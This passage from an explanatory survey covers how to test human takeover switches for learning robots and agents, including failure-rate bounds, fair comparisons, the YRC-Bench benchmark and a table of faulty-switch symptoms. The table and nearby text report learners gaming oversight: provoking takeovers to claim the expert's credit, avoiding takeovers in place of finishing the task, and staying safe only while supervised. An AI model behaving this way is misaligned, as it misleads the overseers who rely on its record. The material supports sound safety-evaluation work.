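If a designer accepts a weaker standard, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The required number grows rapidly if failures occur and their observed rate is close to 5%. The paper suggests adding episodes only while the policy could still pass. The experimenters should fix the rule for adding episodes in advance and account for it in the calculation, because a policy that gets repeated chances is more likely to pass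 by luck.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that the 25.9% bound after ten clean trials is the highest failure rate those trials cannot rule out, not the chance that the next trial fails. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next trial fails is 8.3%. Even a low failure rate per action can make a failure likely over many actions. At 0.5% per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure.

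### Why training episodes do not count as independent trials

The formula assumes that every episode has the same accident rate and that one outcome does not affect the next. A learner in training breaks this assumption because its policy keeps changing. 3,000 accident-free training episodes may come from 3,000 slightly different policies, and the next update can produce a worse one. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, the probability of a catastrophic move kept rising and falling even after the learner had mastered the game, so accident-free episodes from a safe phase are no evidence of the accident rate in a dangerous one.

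The bound is valid for a saved copy that has stopped learning. If the test includes the switch, the switch must stay fixed too. Any further training requires a new test. The trials may also be related. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can share a setup, an operator or one continuous period of operation. For example, three hundred drives on the same dry afternoon are weak evidence about driving in rain.

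A clean record with a supervisor present may show only that the supervisor is careful and rejects every bad action before it happens. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* concludes that approval records alone cannot show how often the agent would fail without review. Building these records can also take a lot of review. If an agent's true failure rate is 5%, a gate that requires 59 approvals in a row and restarts the count after each rejection needs 392 approvals on average.

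### Making a fair comparison

Comparing two methods at one cutoff each can be misleading. Suppose method A has 20 accidents in training and its learner then succeeds in 80% of tests, while method B has 5 accidents and 70% success. Neither is clearly better. If a stricter cutoff gives A 5 accidents and 75% success, A is better at that level of safety. A fair test therefore involves training each method at several cutoffs and plotting accidents during training against the learner's success rate when it acts alone. This is expensive with human supervisors, so experimenters can run the full sweep in simulation and repeat two or three of the cutoffs with people.

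The methods being compared should also use the same amount of human time, including time spent watching the robot and switching control. Matching only robot time is unfair because one method may use far more human help in the same number of steps. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* compares machine gates at the same amount of expert data, which is fairer but doesn't count time spent watching.

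*DreamVLA* (2026) shows why matching the amount of data is useful. It trained a simulated humanoid robot on four tasks, starting with 200 recordings of an expert program. Three rounds of DAgger then added 600 runs with corrections. A control used 800 plain expert recordings to test whether the extra data alone explained the improvement.

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
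| 200 expert recordings | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 expert recordings | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 200 expert recordings and 600 runs with corrections | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Quadrupling the number of plain recordings made almost no difference, so the gains on tasks 1 and 4 came from the corrections. Each figure comes from 100 test attempts, so the six-point gap on task 2 could be due to chance.

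Many robot experiments are too small to detect differences of this size. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent attempts per policy. The survey also describes a sequential test that lets experimenters stop early and uses up to 32% fewer attempts. But running more attempts with one trained policy cannot show whether the training method would succeed again. Testing that requires several training runs.

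A test that uses only a strong expert can hide a method's weaknesses. Q-OIL's advantage, for example, almost disappeared when the simulated supervisor never failed. Simulated supervisors can also change which method looks best. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' comparison, HIL-SERL did better when takeovers came at random than when they followed single bad actions. Even when simulated and real supervisors produce the same ranking of methods, the success rates may differ. Simulation is therefore useful for choosing which switches to test with people. Those people should not be the designers, who know what the switch requires. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, two of the authors supervised.

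If the learner will eventually work alone, the final test must be done with the switch off, because a learner may be safe only while the switch is on. This happened with the simple height rule that Wagener and colleagues tested. Counting blocked actions gives an earlier warning, because each one might have become an accident. The count leaves out dangers that the switch misses, so it cannot replace the final test.

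### Benchmarks for takeover rules

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a shared test for rules that decide when to call an expert and when to take control back. The paper compares 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. In each test, a learner that has mastered one version of a task faces a different version with an expert program available. Neither the learner nor the expert learns during the test.

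The score subtracts a price for each step that the expert controls:

score = task reward − α · (expert's average reward per step) · (number of expert steps).

Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. With α = 0.5, each expert step subtracts half of that, 0.05, from the score. A run that earns 9 points with 40 expert steps scores 9 − 2 = 7. With α = 1, a run in which the expert takes every step scores about zero. The benchmark repeats the test at six penalty sizes and combines the results into one number, so a method can't win just by doing well at one of them.

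No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, though wins would be spread out in any comparison of 23 methods, many of them close variants. More surprisingly, calling the expert at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated rules in several environments. A new switch should therefore have to beat a random one with the same intervention rate. There was also plenty of room for improvement, since a rule trained directly on the test tasks with the expert did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 environments.

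YRC-Bench also includes a method for choosing a cutoff before the expert is available. The experimenters train a deliberately weak copy of the learner and use the normal learner as the expert on familiar tasks. They then try cutoffs at every tenth percentile of the weak copy's confidence scores and keep the best. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. This result may overstate how well the technique works, because Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak copy.

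The benchmark uses simulated experts and a fixed penalty for help, and its score does not count accidents separately. It tests a switch on a learner that has finished training, so it cannot show whether using the switch during training would produce a good learner. Recent tests of that question mostly use general-purpose simulators such as MetaDrive, or each laboratory's own robot tasks.

### Diagnosing a faulty switch

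Many of the failures that researchers have reported leave a recognisable pattern in the measurements.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accidents in training, many without the switch | The switch acts only when every action is already bad | Look for states where it blocks all actions | SAILR's one-step height rule |
| High success in training, failure alone | The learner provokes takeovers and gets credit for the expert's work | Test saved copies alone and inspect the steps before takeovers | EGPO without a takeover limit |
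| Accidents return late in training | The learner has found situations the switch does not recognise | Watch recordings of the accidents and correct wrong labels | HIRL in Road Runner |
| The learner never outperforms a cautious expert | The switch rejects useful actions because they are different | Repeat with a value trigger or another expert | EGPO behind slow traffic |
| Control changes hands every few steps | Takeovers end before the problem is solved | Plot takeover lengths and make the return rule stricter | SafeDAgger on the peg task |
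| Few takeovers, but the task remains unfinished | Avoiding takeovers is the learner's only goal | Measure task success separately | RLIF's moon lander |
| The learner keeps drifting into near-crashes | Takeovers come too late to correct the first mistake | Measure the time from first mistake to takeover | HG-DAgger with delayed experts |
| The robot fails without asking for help | The trigger's score stays below the cutoff | Replay the failures and test a second trigger | LazyDAgger folding cloth |
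| Alarms in nearly every successful run | Conditions differ from those used to set the cutoff | Recalibrate on successful runs in the new conditions | A towel-folding robot given a crumpled towel |
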